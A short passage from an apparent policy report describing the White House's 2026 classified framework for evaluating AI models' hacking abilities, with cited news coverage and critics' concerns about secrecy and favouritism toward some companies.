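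In August, the White House finished a framework for these reviews. It planned to share the details only with companies that might take part, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The threshold for which models the order covers and the process for measuring their hacking abilities are both classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the hacking tests secret makes some sense, since a provider could train its model on them, but the deadlines, remedies and appeals could be public without helping anyone cheat. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, warn that the secrecy may let officials quietly decide which companies get a head start.
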